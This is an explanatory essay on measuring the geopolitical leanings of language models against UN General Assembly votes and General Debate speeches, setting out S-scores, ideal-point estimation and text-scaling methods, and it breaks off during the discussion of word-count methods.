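# Whose national viewpoints language models default to on contested international questions

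## What does it mean for a language model to have a national viewpoint?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. People ask these chatbots about disputes between states, usually without saying whose side they want to hear. The answers are often closer to some governments' positions than to others'. Researchers have begun to measure which governments' positions the answers are closest to, and how close, partly with methods that political scientists developed to compare states.

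On 16 December 2020, the UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, adopted a resolution on the right to food (A/RES/75/179). The vote was 187 in favour and 2 against, with no abstentions, according to the Assembly's official record, *The right to food* (2020). Israel and the United States voted against it, according to the UN's press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts 48 Third Committee Resolutions*. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) later put the text to four models as one item in a much larger voting test: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. All four answered in favour, including the three from American companies, whose answers differed from the US government's vote.

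A model that answers yes has not thereby sided with Cuba, which sponsored the draft, or with China and Russia, which voted for it. Nor does the American no vote mean that the United States is indifferent to hunger. The resolution's first operative clause calls hunger "an outrage and a violation of human dignity", which few people would dispute. Other provisions deal with trade, technology transfer, financing and the responsibilities of states. The United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 11 Drafts Covering Use of Mercenaries* reports that the American delegate explained her government's opposition to the next year's version in November 2021, after a change of president. She said that the United States does not recognise a right to food, because the right lacks a definition in international law, and that the concept of "food sovereignty" could justify protectionism that would harm food security.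 A model asked only about the substance of the text can endorse the core principle without taking a view on these legal and trade arguments.

### Why anyone would want to know

Chatbots are still a minor source of news, though a growing one. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, 10% of respondents said they use a chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source. How people use chatbots for news probably matters more than how many do. Across 45 markets, 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. That last use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which both score low on press freedom. A lean towards one government's account can affect such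 a judgment more easily than it can affect a bare headline.

Chupilkin describes governments starting to use language models in policy analysis, procurement, diplomacy and public administration, where the models' unprompted evaluations can affect which options look moderate or legitimate. Several governments are also paying for "sovereign AI", a domestic capacity to build or control advanced systems, partly because they worry about how foreign systems behave. On the right to food, an American official would have been wrong in all three cases to assume, as they reasonably might, that a model from a domestic company starts from the national policy line.

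### Government, public, favour, knowledge

"The model has an American viewpoint" could mean at least four things, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

Having an American viewpoint could mean that a model's answers agree with the American government's. The comparison is then with a *state position*, which is what a government officially says or votes for. On the right to food, each of the four models agreed with 187 governments and disagreed with two, including the United States. This establishes that the models differ from Washington on this text, but it is almost useless for deciding which government a model is closest to, because a yes matches China, Russia, Cuba and more than 180 others. An abstention would have matched no government. Governments that vote together on food vote differently on sanctions or the death penalty, so any claim about closeness needs a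 great many votes.

An American viewpoint could also mean agreement with what Americans think. In October 2008, the Program on International Policy Attitudes' *Obama, McCain Supporters Agree Government Responsible For Ensuring Basic Healthcare* reported broad agreement among Americans, including clear majorities of both candidates' supporters, that government is responsible for ensuring that citizens can meet their basic needs for food. *World Publics See Government as Responsible For Ensuring Basic Healthcare*, a 21-nation poll from the same project, found that an average of nine in ten people agreed. A survey by Action Against Hunger, a charity that campaigns on the issue, found that 90% of Americans call access to healthy, affordable food a basic human right. So a yes contradicts the American government but is probably closer to the American public's view. This is uncertain because the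 pollsters asked about a principle, while the Assembly voted on a long document. A person can think that the state should make sure people eat and still dislike the clauses on technology transfer.

A third reading concerns favour, meaning whether the model judges the United States favourably when asked about it. To test this, someone might describe a naval incident and ask which side behaved worse, or attribute the same act first to one country and then to another. The right-to-food question didn't call for that kind of judgment. States often disagree with countries they favour. On the day of the food vote, Canada's delegate called Canada a strong ally and close friend of Israel, and Canada then supported a resolution on Palestinian self-determination that Israel opposed. A model could likewise reject the American position on many resolutions and still give the United States the benefit of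 the doubt whenever its conduct comes up. Earlier studies that Chupilkin summarises find that models treat countries unequally, both in how prominently and in how favourably they present them.

Knowing a country's position is different from sharing it. A model may correctly report that the United States voted no in 2020, and explain why, yet answer yes when asked for its own vote. Another may answer yes without knowing how the United States voted. Claims about how a country voted can be checked against the voting record, but the record can't settle whether the Assembly should have adopted the text. Knowledge and viewpoint can still influence each other. Chupilkin's prompt withheld the result of the vote but included the resolution's symbol, title and date, so a model trained on text containing the voting record might have drawn on it. The answers alone don't show whether any model did.

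The distinction between what a model knows about a country's position and the model's own answer also matters in practice. A diplomat who asks for a briefing on the American objection needs the model's knowledge, not its own answer. A student who asks whether food is a human right gets that answer, or something shaped by it, and may never learn that a government objected.

### How a model comes to have an answer at all

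Developers make a chatbot's model in two stages, the first of which is *pretraining*. The developer takes a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and runs it over an enormous body of text, such as web pages, books, news and official documents. At each point, the network computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. It will tend to continue a Cuban delegate's speech as the Cuban delegate and an American explanation of vote as the American.

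*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example conversations, then on ratings in which people or other models mark some answers as better than others. This training adjusts the model's numbers to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The resulting assistant responds in a fairly consistent manner and tends to take particular positions on contested questions, whether or not the developer ever considered those questions.

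Either pretraining or post-training could explain the four yes answers on food. The pretraining text may contain far more declarations that hunger is intolerable than legal objections to the phrase "right to food", and post-training may favour kind, public-spirited replies. Chupilkin offers both explanations and a third, that models are generally reluctant to reject language an institution has already adopted, but concedes that the voting test cannot distinguish between them.

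A model's *default position* is the answer it gives when nobody has assigned it a country, a role or a persona. To elicit this, the voting prompt asked each model to judge the proposal "based only on its substantive content", told it not to assume that it represented any country, government, organisation or political group, and required a one-word reply of support, abstain or oppose. Telling the model to answer as the American representative would have largely tested its knowledge instead of its default position.

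The default is still an answer to a particular question in a particular form. The prompt was in English and required a one-word answer, whereas in ordinary conversation a chatbot can set out both sides without choosing one. Each model also answered only once per resolution, and because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, a second try could have produced a different answer. Chupilkin says the result might also change for reasons such as a model update, a different language or an instruction to reason further.

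For the same reason, the word "preference", which researchers borrow from the study of states, has a narrow meaning when they apply it to models. Chupilkin uses it as shorthand for "a revealed position under a fixed protocol", meaning the answer the model gave when asked in a particular way. It does not imply that the model believes anything about food or wants anything from the Assembly, and a match with a government's vote does not imply that the model shares the government's reasons. Political scientists cannot directly observe states' motives either, which is part of why their methods transfer to models as readily as they do.

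### The two UN records

Comparing a model's answers with states' positions requires a record of those positions. The UN General Assembly produces two such records, each covering nearly every country over many decades.

One record of governments' positions is their votes in the UN General Assembly. Each member state has one vote, whatever its population, and the *permanent five* (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which can veto decisions in the Security Council, have no veto in the Assembly. Most Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations, with the UN's own budget the main exception. A government can therefore vote for a text without taking on much of an obligation, and its vote is best read as an official statement of position. Drafts usually go through a committee first. The right-to-food text went to the Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian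 and human rights questions. The United Nations' *Social, Humanitarian & Cultural Issues (Third Committee)*, a table of that committee's decisions, shows that the text passed there by 186 to 2 on 17 November 2020, a month before the full Assembly took it up.

In a *recorded vote*, the UN lists each state's yes, no or abstention by name. Many texts are adopted without one. The Third Committee approved 50 drafts in 2020, 31 of them by consensus. The United Nations (2025) reported that the Assembly held recorded votes on half of the 40 texts it adopted from its Fourth Committee on 5 December 2025. A vote happens because some state wants one. In 2021, for example, Cuba's delegate complained that the United States had blocked consensus on the food text four years in a row. The voting record therefore shows the disputes that some state chose to make public and leaves out most of what states agree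 on.

It also leaves out some disagreement. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on human rights in North Korea without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 35 Texts of Its Third Committee*, North Korea had declined to ask for a vote, saying that nobody could ever regard the text as a consensus. In 2020 the Third Committee rejected one American amendment to a text on obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, by 153 to 1 with 11 abstentions, then passed the text without a vote.

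Even a recorded vote gives only a rough indication of a state's position. On the day of the food resolution, the Maldives voted against a moratorium on the death penalty while telling the Assembly that it had kept an informal moratorium for more than half a century. Eswatini's delegate explained that her delegation had voted yes to the same text in committee by mistake and would now abstain. States can vote only yes, no or abstain, so those that want to record a reservation, such as one about paragraph 13, do so in a speech.

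The other record is speeches. The *General Debate* opens the Assembly's session each September. For about a week, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers give one speech per state, mostly reading prepared statements with little debate. The University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus* holds transcripts from every member state going back to 1946. In these speeches a government chooses its own subjects and how much time to give them, whereas in a vote it responds to a text that someone else usually wrote. In 2025 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, used his speech to press for climate action, attack the Trump administration and call for an armed force to protect Palestinians. He could not have expressed all of this in a vote. But speeches are harder to compare than votes, which can be counted as yes, no or abstention, because researchers first need a way to turn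 words into positions.

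## How are states' positions estimated from their Assembly votes?

A single vote, like the one on the right to food, cannot show which governments hold similar positions, so political scientists combine hundreds or thousands of votes, usually in one of two ways. They either count how often two states vote alike or use the whole pattern of votes to estimate each state's position on a common scale. The two methods can rank the same states differently, and neither works well for a voter that says yes to almost everything.

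### Counting agreements: the S-score

The political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced the *S-score* in 1999, and it soon became the usual measure of how similar two states' foreign policies are. To calculate it, write −1 for each no, 0 for each abstention and 1 for each yes. For every resolution on which both states voted, subtract one state's number from the other's and square the difference. A yes against a no gives 2² = 4, the largest possible value, so over N resolutions the total cannot exceed 4N. The score is

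S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) ÷ 4N

Here are four invented votes by two states:

| Resolution | State A | State B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (1) | yes (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes (1) | abstain (0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | abstain (0) | no (−1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no (−1) | yes (1) | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6 out of a possible 16, so S = 1 − 6/16 = 0.625. S ranges from 0 for states that always oppose each other to 1 for states that always vote alike.

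Chupilkin uses this scale, but not all published S-scores do. *Choice or Circumstance?* (Häge, 2011) explains that Signorino and Ritter's original scale runs from −1 to 1, and most studies have used plain differences instead of squared ones. With the original scale and plain differences, the four votes above score exactly 0. Squaring makes a yes against a no count four times as much as a yes against an abstention. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, see no compelling reason for that ratio and use two to one instead.

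A more serious problem is that S is high for any two states that both vote yes often. Suppose two states vote independently, each voting yes on 90% of resolutions and no on the rest. They will both vote yes 81% of the time and both vote no 1% of the time, so S will be about 0.82. Two states that independently vote yes half the time will score about 0.5, so the first pair will look much friendlier even though its votes are just as unrelated.

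Häge gives a sharper example about alliances that applies directly to votes. In the voting version, two states vote on ten resolutions. Each votes yes on eight and no on two, and they never oppose the same resolution. They therefore disagree on four of the ten, which gives an S of 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. That looks like moderate agreement, even though the states disagreed as often as they could have with only two no votes each.

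The remedy is to compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Two states with these habits, voting independently, would disagree 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The corrected score is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, or 1 − 0.40/0.32 = −0.25. A score of zero means agreement at the level of chance, so this pair agrees less often than chance predicts. The correction also makes a large difference with real data. When Häge calculated S from states' alliances, Britain appeared more similar to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. The corrected scores for Britain and China were negative for most of that period.

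Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on how well two raters agree, uses each voter's own rate of yes votes and does not penalize a gap between the two rates. Scott's pi assumes that both voters share a single underlying rate, so it counts a gap as disagreement. Häge thinks pi suits Assembly votes better. Voting yes is no harder for a delegate than voting no, so a government that votes yes more often probably does support more of what the Assembly proposes. That reasoning seems right for governments but less obviously right for a language model, which might tend to answer yes regardless of the proposal.

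### Inferring a position: the ideal-point model

In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) estimated an *ideal point*, a position on a single scale, for each state in each session from 1946 to 2012. Their method assumes that some votes reveal much more about a state than others. Some resolutions get support from almost every government, while others split the Assembly the same way year after year. The model infers from the votes which kind each resolution is.

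It begins with a quantity nobody can observe, which is how much a state favours a particular resolution:

Z = β × θ + noise

θ (theta) is the state's ideal point in that session. β (beta) belongs to the resolution, and measures how strongly support for it depends on a state's position, and in which direction. If β is positive, states high on the scale tend to favour the text. If it is negative, states low on the scale do. The noise is a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and covers everything else that might affect the vote, from a local interest to a delegate's mistake.

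Each resolution also has two *cutpoints*, which turn Z into a vote. The state votes no if Z is below the lower cutpoint, votes yes if Z is above the upper one, and abstains if Z is between them. A popular resolution has low cutpoints, so even a state with little enthusiasm for it votes yes.

Take an invented resolution with β = −1 and cutpoints at −1 and −0.5. Consider a state at 2.2, about where Chupilkin's estimates put the United States in this century. For this state β × θ is −2.2, well below the lower cutpoint. It votes no unless the noise lifts Z by more than 1.2, and a bell curve stays below 1.2 about 88.5% of the time. For a state at −0.2, β × θ is 0.2, and it votes yes unless the noise pulls Z down by more than 0.7, which gives a probability of about 0.76. The full set of probabilities, with a state in between for comparison, is:

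| State's position (θ) | No | Abstain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| −0.2 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.758 |
| Any position, if β were 0 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.691 |

Estimation uses the table in reverse, inferring a state's position from its vote. A state at −0.2 is about 17 times as likely to vote yes as a state at 2.2 (0.758 against 0.045), so a yes is strong evidence for the lower of these two positions. In the bottom row, where β is 0, every state has the same chance of voting yes, so neither a yes nor a no is evidence about position. The S-score would still give that vote the same weight as any other.

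The computer has to estimate the βs, the cutpoints and the positions from the votes alone. It starts from guesses, repeatedly adjusts each value based on the others, and stores thousands of sets of values that fit the votes well. The average of a state's stored positions is its estimated position, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. Chupilkin's version uses 841,403 votes by states on 5,555 resolutions. For about 13% of the β values, separate runs of the calculation differed too much to pass a standard check, a problem Chupilkin links to resolutions that carry little information anyway.

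To make the estimates usable over time, the method also starts from the assumption, called a *prior*, that a state's position this session is close to its position last session. The state's votes can shift the estimate, but a few unusual ones won't shift it far. The drawback is that the method may spread a sudden change of policy over several sessions.

The other assumption is that a repeated resolution has the same β and cutpoints every time. This helps separate changes in states' positions from changes in the agenda. If a state votes no twice in one session and six times in the next, it may have changed its policy, or other states may have proposed harsher texts. But the Assembly votes on many of the same resolutions repeatedly, and under this assumption, a change in a state's vote on one of them reflects either the state or noise. These repeated texts therefore keep the scale comparable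 across sessions. Bailey and colleagues reported 799 pairs of them, and Chupilkin's automated matching, which runs to 2025, sorted 1,360 votes into recurring items.

The estimated positions have no natural unit or direction. Doubling every position and halving every β would predict the same votes, and so would reversing all the signs. Researchers therefore set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. They also put the United States above Russia by convention, so a positive number doesn't mean that a state's position is better. Chupilkin closely reproduced the published positions by re-estimating the model with settings as close as possible to the original ones. The new positions correlated with the published ones at 0.987 and differed from them by an average of 0.113 standard deviations.

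The two measures can differ on which state is closest to a voter, as an invented example shows. Voter X votes yes on ten resolutions. Eight of them have a β near 0, and the other two divide the Assembly sharply. State B votes yes on the eight and no on the two. State C votes no on three of the eight and yes on the other seven resolutions. S is 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, so B is closer to X by that measure. An ideal-point model would put C closer, because only the two divisive votes carry much information about position.

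Neither method fully solves the problem of a *yes-leaning* voter, a state that supports most proposals regardless of their content. The cutpoints allow for some texts being popular with everybody, but the equation has no term for a state's general tendency to vote yes, so the model treats that tendency as a position. If some of the divisive texts attract states at the top of the scale and others attract states at the bottom, a state that approves them all will end up near the middle. If the United States opposes most of the divisive texts, the same state will end up far from the United States without having any view about it.

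### What does the scale measure?

Researchers must work out what the estimated scale measures by looking at where states and resolutions fall on it. Bailey and colleagues interpret it as a state's position toward the US-led liberal order, meaning roughly the institutions and principles that the United States and its allies have promoted since 1945. As evidence, they report that the positions correlate strongly with measures of liberalism. Democracies and countries open to foreign capital tend to vote more like the United States.

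This reading is weakest at the bottom of the scale. During the Cold War, the communist states were there, and they had their own ideology. Bailey and Voeten describe the states at that end since then as a "hodgepodge" with little in common except opposition to Western liberalism. Lees (2023) disagrees in *The endurance of the G77 in international relations*. The Group of 77, or G77, is a coalition of developing countries that formed in 1964 and now has 134 members. Lees argues that colonial rule and a weak position in the world economy gave its members a shared outlook on foreign policy, in which they value sovereignty and object to unequal international rules. Many of them are democracies. Brazil voted very differently from the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, even though it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promoted disarmament and campaigned against hunger in those decades,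 none of which looks illiberal.

Lees tested the argument on votes from 1970 to 2015, controlling for how undemocratic or illiberal each state was, and found that illiberalism at home could not fully explain the G77's distance from the United States. Lees cites figures showing that G77 members voted together more than 75% of the time between 1999 and 2010. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because states that mostly vote yes will often agree by chance, the same reason that S overstates their similarity. A regression also can't easily separate shared ideas from shared interests in aid and trade. Still, the main point seems right, and the estimates remain usable if they are read more narrowly. A low position shows that a state votes differently from the United States, but not that it is illiberal or sympathises with Russia, which shares that end of the scale with much of the developing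 world.

A single scale may also be too little to capture states' positions. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) looked for a second dimension and found a stable division between rich and poor countries, alongside the Cold War one, from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. The G77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that stayed outside the Cold War blocs, controlled enough of the agenda to keep that division before the Assembly. Before and after those two decades, the second dimension was sometimes important but unstable and hard to interpret.

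Bailey and Voeten conclude that one dimension is enough for most purposes and loses little explanatory power. They add that researchers studying a particular subject, such as the Middle East, human rights or arms control, might do better with estimates for that subject alone. A single overall position can hide disagreement on a particular subject. Chupilkin makes the same point about models, noting that one could be near Russia overall and still disagree with it sharply about Ukraine.

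Bridging sessions by holding a repeated resolution's β and cutpoints fixed assumes that the text means the same thing to governments each time, and that one unchanging scale explains the votes on it. Häge and Hug point to two studies of similar bridges in research on the US Congress, which found that the necessary assumptions almost never held. Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, found that states did considerable switching on repeated resolutions. That switching might reflect the movement the model is meant to measure or a change in what the resolution stood for, and the model can't separate the two.

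A claim that Brazil moved away from the United States between 1990 and 2010 relies heavily on the bridges, but a claim about which states were closest to Brazil in 2010 hardly depends on them, since all the states were voting on the same texts that year. Finding the nearest government is also a comparison within a single year, so this objection matters less for it.

### Do votes show what governments want?

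Even a perfect scale would be affected by flaws in the voting data, one of which is that most decisions never produce a recorded vote. Häge and Hug report that studies using only recorded votes ignored between 50% and 90% of the Assembly's decisions on resolutions, depending on the year, between 1945 and 2011. They illustrate the effect with invented votes by the United States and the Soviet Union on ten resolutions, identical in two successive years. The Assembly adopts two of the ten by consensus in the first year and four in the second. If all ten are counted, the two states' disagreement is 0.40 in both years. If the consensus resolutions are left out, it rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so relations appear to worsen even though neither state changed its votes.

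To include consensus decisions, Häge and Hug count each one as a yes vote from every state. Governments sometimes join a consensus reluctantly, as they sometimes do when they vote yes. Leaving these decisions out makes fairly little difference when finding a state's nearest neighbours. If the two states in the first table had also joined six consensus decisions, their S would have risen from 0.625 to 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. The gap between S and 1 would have shrunk by the same proportion for every other pair with the same attendance, so their ranking would not have changed. In an ideal-point model, a unanimous text does little to separate states' estimated positions. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) instead uses lists of the states that sponsored each draft. A draft can have sponsors even if it never comes to a vote.

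Leaving out consensus decisions distorts the size of the distances between states' estimated positions, especially for the United States, which is so often in the minority when the Assembly votes. The IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, puts the share of Assembly decisions made by consensus at 70 to 80%. These include texts on the Rohingya in Myanmar and on the small-arms trade that the United States considered important and supported.

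Governments also vote under pressure. Since 1983, American law has required the State Department to identify the Assembly votes that matter most to the United States, and the American aid agency to consider how countries voted on them. Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* reviews several studies that found the United States buying votes with aid. Countries vote with the United States more often on these key votes than on others, but this alone is weak evidence of influence because the State Department chooses which votes to call key. The behavior of new leaders is stronger evidence, since they often move their countries closer to the American position on key votes but much less on other votes. China also appears to influence how countries vote.

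Key votes are a small part of the record, though. In the 1980s the State Department picked ten per session, while Chupilkin's data contain 5,555 resolutions, about 70 per session. An analyst who suspects pressure can drop the key votes and see whether the positions change. A vote that a government sold is poor evidence of what its leaders privately want, but it is still the government's official position, which is what a comparison with state positions needs.

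Sometimes a government avoids the choice by missing the vote. States miss around 10% of recorded votes, and both S and the ideal-point model normally treat these as missing information. *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse 2022) shows that many of these absences have political causes. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes two years' dues can lose its vote, and UN reports listed 54 countries as facing such a ban between 1990 and 2014. In nearly half of the cases where a state missed more than half of a year's votes, it had debts of this kind. Most of the countries with such debts are poor.

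Other absences look deliberate. Coggins and Morse counted a state as strategically absent if it skipped one vote and cast another on the same day, which happened in about 3% of cases. In 1995, after France and China had tested nuclear weapons, both governments lobbied against a resolution calling for an end to all testing. Forty-four states abstained, and another 22 missed that vote but cast others that day. In 2014, Israel was absent when the Assembly condemned the referendum that Russia had used to annex Crimea. Russia welcomed the absence and the United States resented it, but it appears in the data only as a missing vote. One State Department official told the researchers that the Security Council's five permanent members quietly encourage small countries to stay away when they are under pressure from both sides.

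Statisticians can account for missing votes instead of leaving them blank. Kim, Niu and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Network Model*, built a model of Assembly voting that allows for two types of missing data. Missing votes mostly affect the estimates for small and poor states, whose positions may rest on few votes and on the assumption that they stayed near last year's position. The five permanent members of the Security Council miss very few votes. China missed only one a year from 2002 to 2007, but in four of those years that vote concerned nuclear weapons or disarmament, so those absences were probably deliberate.

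Abstentions are also hard to interpret. S places an abstention exactly halfway between yes and no. The ideal-point model lets the width of the middle band vary between resolutions, but it too treats an abstention as milder than a no. *Signalling opposition or struggling to compromise?* proposes that some governments abstain because the parties in a coalition cannot agree on yes or no. Such an abstention would average two strong opinions rather than reflect a mild one. This may be tolerable when estimating one position per state, since a divided government has no clearer official line to report, but it is a reason not to read much into any one abstention.

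Finally, the voting record contains mistakes. Since 1954 delegations have been able to tell the UN afterwards how they had meant to vote. The correction is noted in the minutes but doesn't change the result. On 24 December 2024, when the Assembly held 38 recorded votes in two and a quarter hours, the United States voted for two paragraphs of a resolution on the effects of nuclear war, then reported that it had meant to vote against both. Heraty and Kilby found that older datasets, including the one behind the original ideal points, sometimes record the first vote and sometimes the corrected one. A newer database records the two separately, so researchers can run the analysis both ways. The ideal-point model also has a noise term, partly to allow for such mistakes, and a few of them among dozens of votes should not move a state's estimated position far. Some corrections may instead be tactical,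 since a government draws less attention by displeasing a powerful state in the minutes than in the hall.

Another way to address these faults is to rely less on votes. Gallop and Minhas (2021), in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, argue that S and ideal points both miss patterns involving more than two states at a time, such as groups whose members share the same friends and rivals. They combine votes with alliances in a single statistical model, and the resulting measure predicts conflicts between states much better than either older measure when tested on data not used to fit it. This is a strong reason to use it for studying war, but a weaker one for comparing stated positions, because alliances reflect geography and military need as well as opinion, and a language model has no alliances to compare with a state's. Speeches are a more useful supplement to votes here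 because governments write their own.

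## How are states' positions estimated from General Debate speeches, and could a model be placed among them?

For decades researchers could not easily analyse General Debate speeches in bulk, because the UN library held those from before 1992 only as poor images of typewritten pages. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, turned the images into text and released the UN General Debate Corpus, with 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014. Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi (2025), in *Words to unite nations*, extended it back to 1946. It now has more than 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, including some that no longer exist. All the text in the 2017 release is in English, with the UN's official translation where a leader spoke another language. Speeches got shorter as UN membership grew, from an average of about 8,200 words in 1970 (70 speeches in the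 corpus) to about 1,450 in 2014 (193 speeches).

With a corpus like this, researchers can use *text scaling*, which means placing speakers on a scale from the words they use.

### What a speech can add to a vote

No UN decision depends on a General Debate speech, so other governments have less reason to pressure the speaker. A German diplomat told Baturo and colleagues that these speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Small states use them to raise complaints that no resolution addresses. In 2014, for example, Antigua and Barbuda's representative told the Assembly that the United States had not complied with a World Trade Organization ruling that it owed his country compensation.

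Speeches can also show hostility that votes don't. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus, and Greek and Turkish fighter jets fought in the air. Yet Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2018) note in *Disunited Nations?* that the two countries' ideal points that year, estimated from their Assembly votes, were closer than those of any other pair of NATO members. The votes correctly reflected their shared alliance, but in their General Debate speeches each government blamed the other at length for the crisis.

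Speeches made free of pressure can still be tactical. In 2012 President Obama told the Assembly that the United States would do what it must to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon. A year later he said that America was not seeking regime change and respected Iranians' right to peaceful nuclear energy. The two governments were holding secret talks at the time. Tony Blair privately congratulated George W. Bush on his 2002 speech making the case against Iraq, saying it put them on "exactly the right strategy to get the job done". Such a speech is still an official position, as is a vote cast under pressure, but it may reflect a negotiating tactic that the government drops by the next session.

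### Counting words

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a method tested mainly on party manifestos. The researcher picks a few *reference texts* and assigns each a position. For the 2014 General Debate, Baturo and colleagues gave the American speech +1 and the Russian speech −1. Each word then gets a score based on how often it appears in each speech.

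Suppose the American speech uses some word 2 times per 1,000 words and the Russian speech uses it 8 times. Someone who came across the word in one of these speeches, without knowing which, would have a 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2 chance of reading the American speech and a 0.8 chance of reading the Russian one. The word's score is the average of the two positions, weighted by those chances:

0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

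A word that both speeches use equally often scores 0. To place a third country's speech, the researcher averages the scores of its words. If 10% of the words score −0.6, 20% score +0.5 and the other 70% score 0, the speech scores −0.06 + 0.10 = +0.04.

Most speeches score near the middle because most words in any speech are ordinary ones. Laver and colleagues therefore stretch the results, multiplying each speech's distance from the average by whatever number gives the scored speeches the same spread as the reference texts. That number depends on which speeches are in the set, so adding a few hundred chatbot answers would change every country's stretched score even though no government had said anything new. Laver and colleagues recommend always reporting the unstretched scores as well, and those are safer for a comparison with a model.

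Wordscores needs only word counts, so a researcher can use it on a language they can't read. But its scale reflects every difference in wording between the two reference speeches, whether it comes from policy, the speechwriters' habits or the subjects each government chose that year. Some of the difference may even come from translation, since the American speech is written in English and the Russian one normally isn't. A British or Australian speech could be placed on the American side partly for that reason, and so could a chatbot's answers in English.

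The probability that a text is American rather than Russian is a poor measure of where it falls between the two countries' positions. Perry and Benoit (2017), in *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model*, show the problem with a 1991 confidence debate in the Irish parliament, using three party leaders' speeches as references to place the other 55 speeches. The typical speech was assigned to one side with odds of more than 10⁸⁵ to 1, and longer speeches tended to look more extreme, because the odds measure how much evidence there is about which side a text belongs to, and a longer text contains more evidence. A long chatbot answer would likewise look more partisan than a short one with the same content. Perry and Benoit's alternative estimates the share of the time that a speaker talks like each side's leaders. It can therefore place a speaker between the sides, such as Noel Davern, a member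 of the governing party who defended the government while conceding that the financial scandals had happened. The votes couldn't show such differences, because every legislator in that debate voted with their party.

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, did away with reference texts altogether. Their method, Wordfish, assumes that the number of times a speech uses a word follows this equation:

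log(expected count) = α + ψ + θ × β

α depends on the length of the speech and ψ on how common the word is. θ (the speaker's position) and β (how strongly the use of the word depends on it) work as in the ideal-point model of votes, with words in place of resolutions. Take a speech of average length (α = 0) and a word that a speaker in the middle would use twice (ψ = log 2, about 0.69), with a β of 0.7. A speaker at θ = +1 should use the word about 4 times and a speaker at θ = −1 about once. If β were 0, both should use it twice. The computer estimates all four sets of numbers from the word counts and, as with votes, the researcher has to work out afterwards what the scale means.

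Wordfish is poorly suited to the General Debate because it needs texts about a single issue, as *A Structural Text-Based Scaling Model for Analyzing Political Discourse* (2024) notes. If a Pacific island's leader spends most of a speech on rising seas and a Gulf state's minister talks about a regional war, Wordfish could put them at opposite ends of a scale even if they expressed no disagreement. The paper instead offers a model that estimates a separate position for each topic.

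The length of the speeches is also a problem. *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) compared both methods with experts' rankings of Danish and German parties, using 254 manifestos. Both did well on the German manifestos, which averaged about 10,300 words, with average correlations of 0.7 for Wordfish and 0.8 for Wordscores. On the Danish ones, which averaged about 1,230 words, Wordscores stayed at 0.8 but Wordfish fell to 0.2. Cutting the German manifestos to Danish length removed roughly half of Wordfish's advantage on the German texts, and the paper attributes the other half to their more ideological language. A General Debate speech is now about as long as a Danish manifesto, and diplomatic prose is probably no more ideological. A chatbot's answer is usually even shorter.

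*Correspondence analysis* compares the same word counts with those expected by chance. If one speech contains 1% of all the words in a session, and "terrorism" appears 500 times in the session, the expected count for that speech is 5, so 15 uses would stand out. The computer finds the scale that accounts for the most of these differences, then a second scale that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

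The resulting positions reflect how much a government talks about one thing rather than another, so a government that condemns terrorism and one that condemns a war fought in the name of stopping it could end up with similar positions. Emphasis can still be politically informative. Baturo and colleagues re-examined a US campaign to get other states to sign agreements not to surrender US citizens to the International Criminal Court. One of their three scales, on which the most important words concerned security and terrorism, helped to predict which governments signed, though they stress that this was only an illustration.

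### From words to meanings

All these methods ignore word order and treat different words as unrelated. Pomeroy and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary states. A says nuclear weapons are bad, B says atom bombs are terrible, and C says atom bombs are good. A word count makes B and C the most similar pair because they share three words in four, although they disagree, while A and B agree but share only one ("are").

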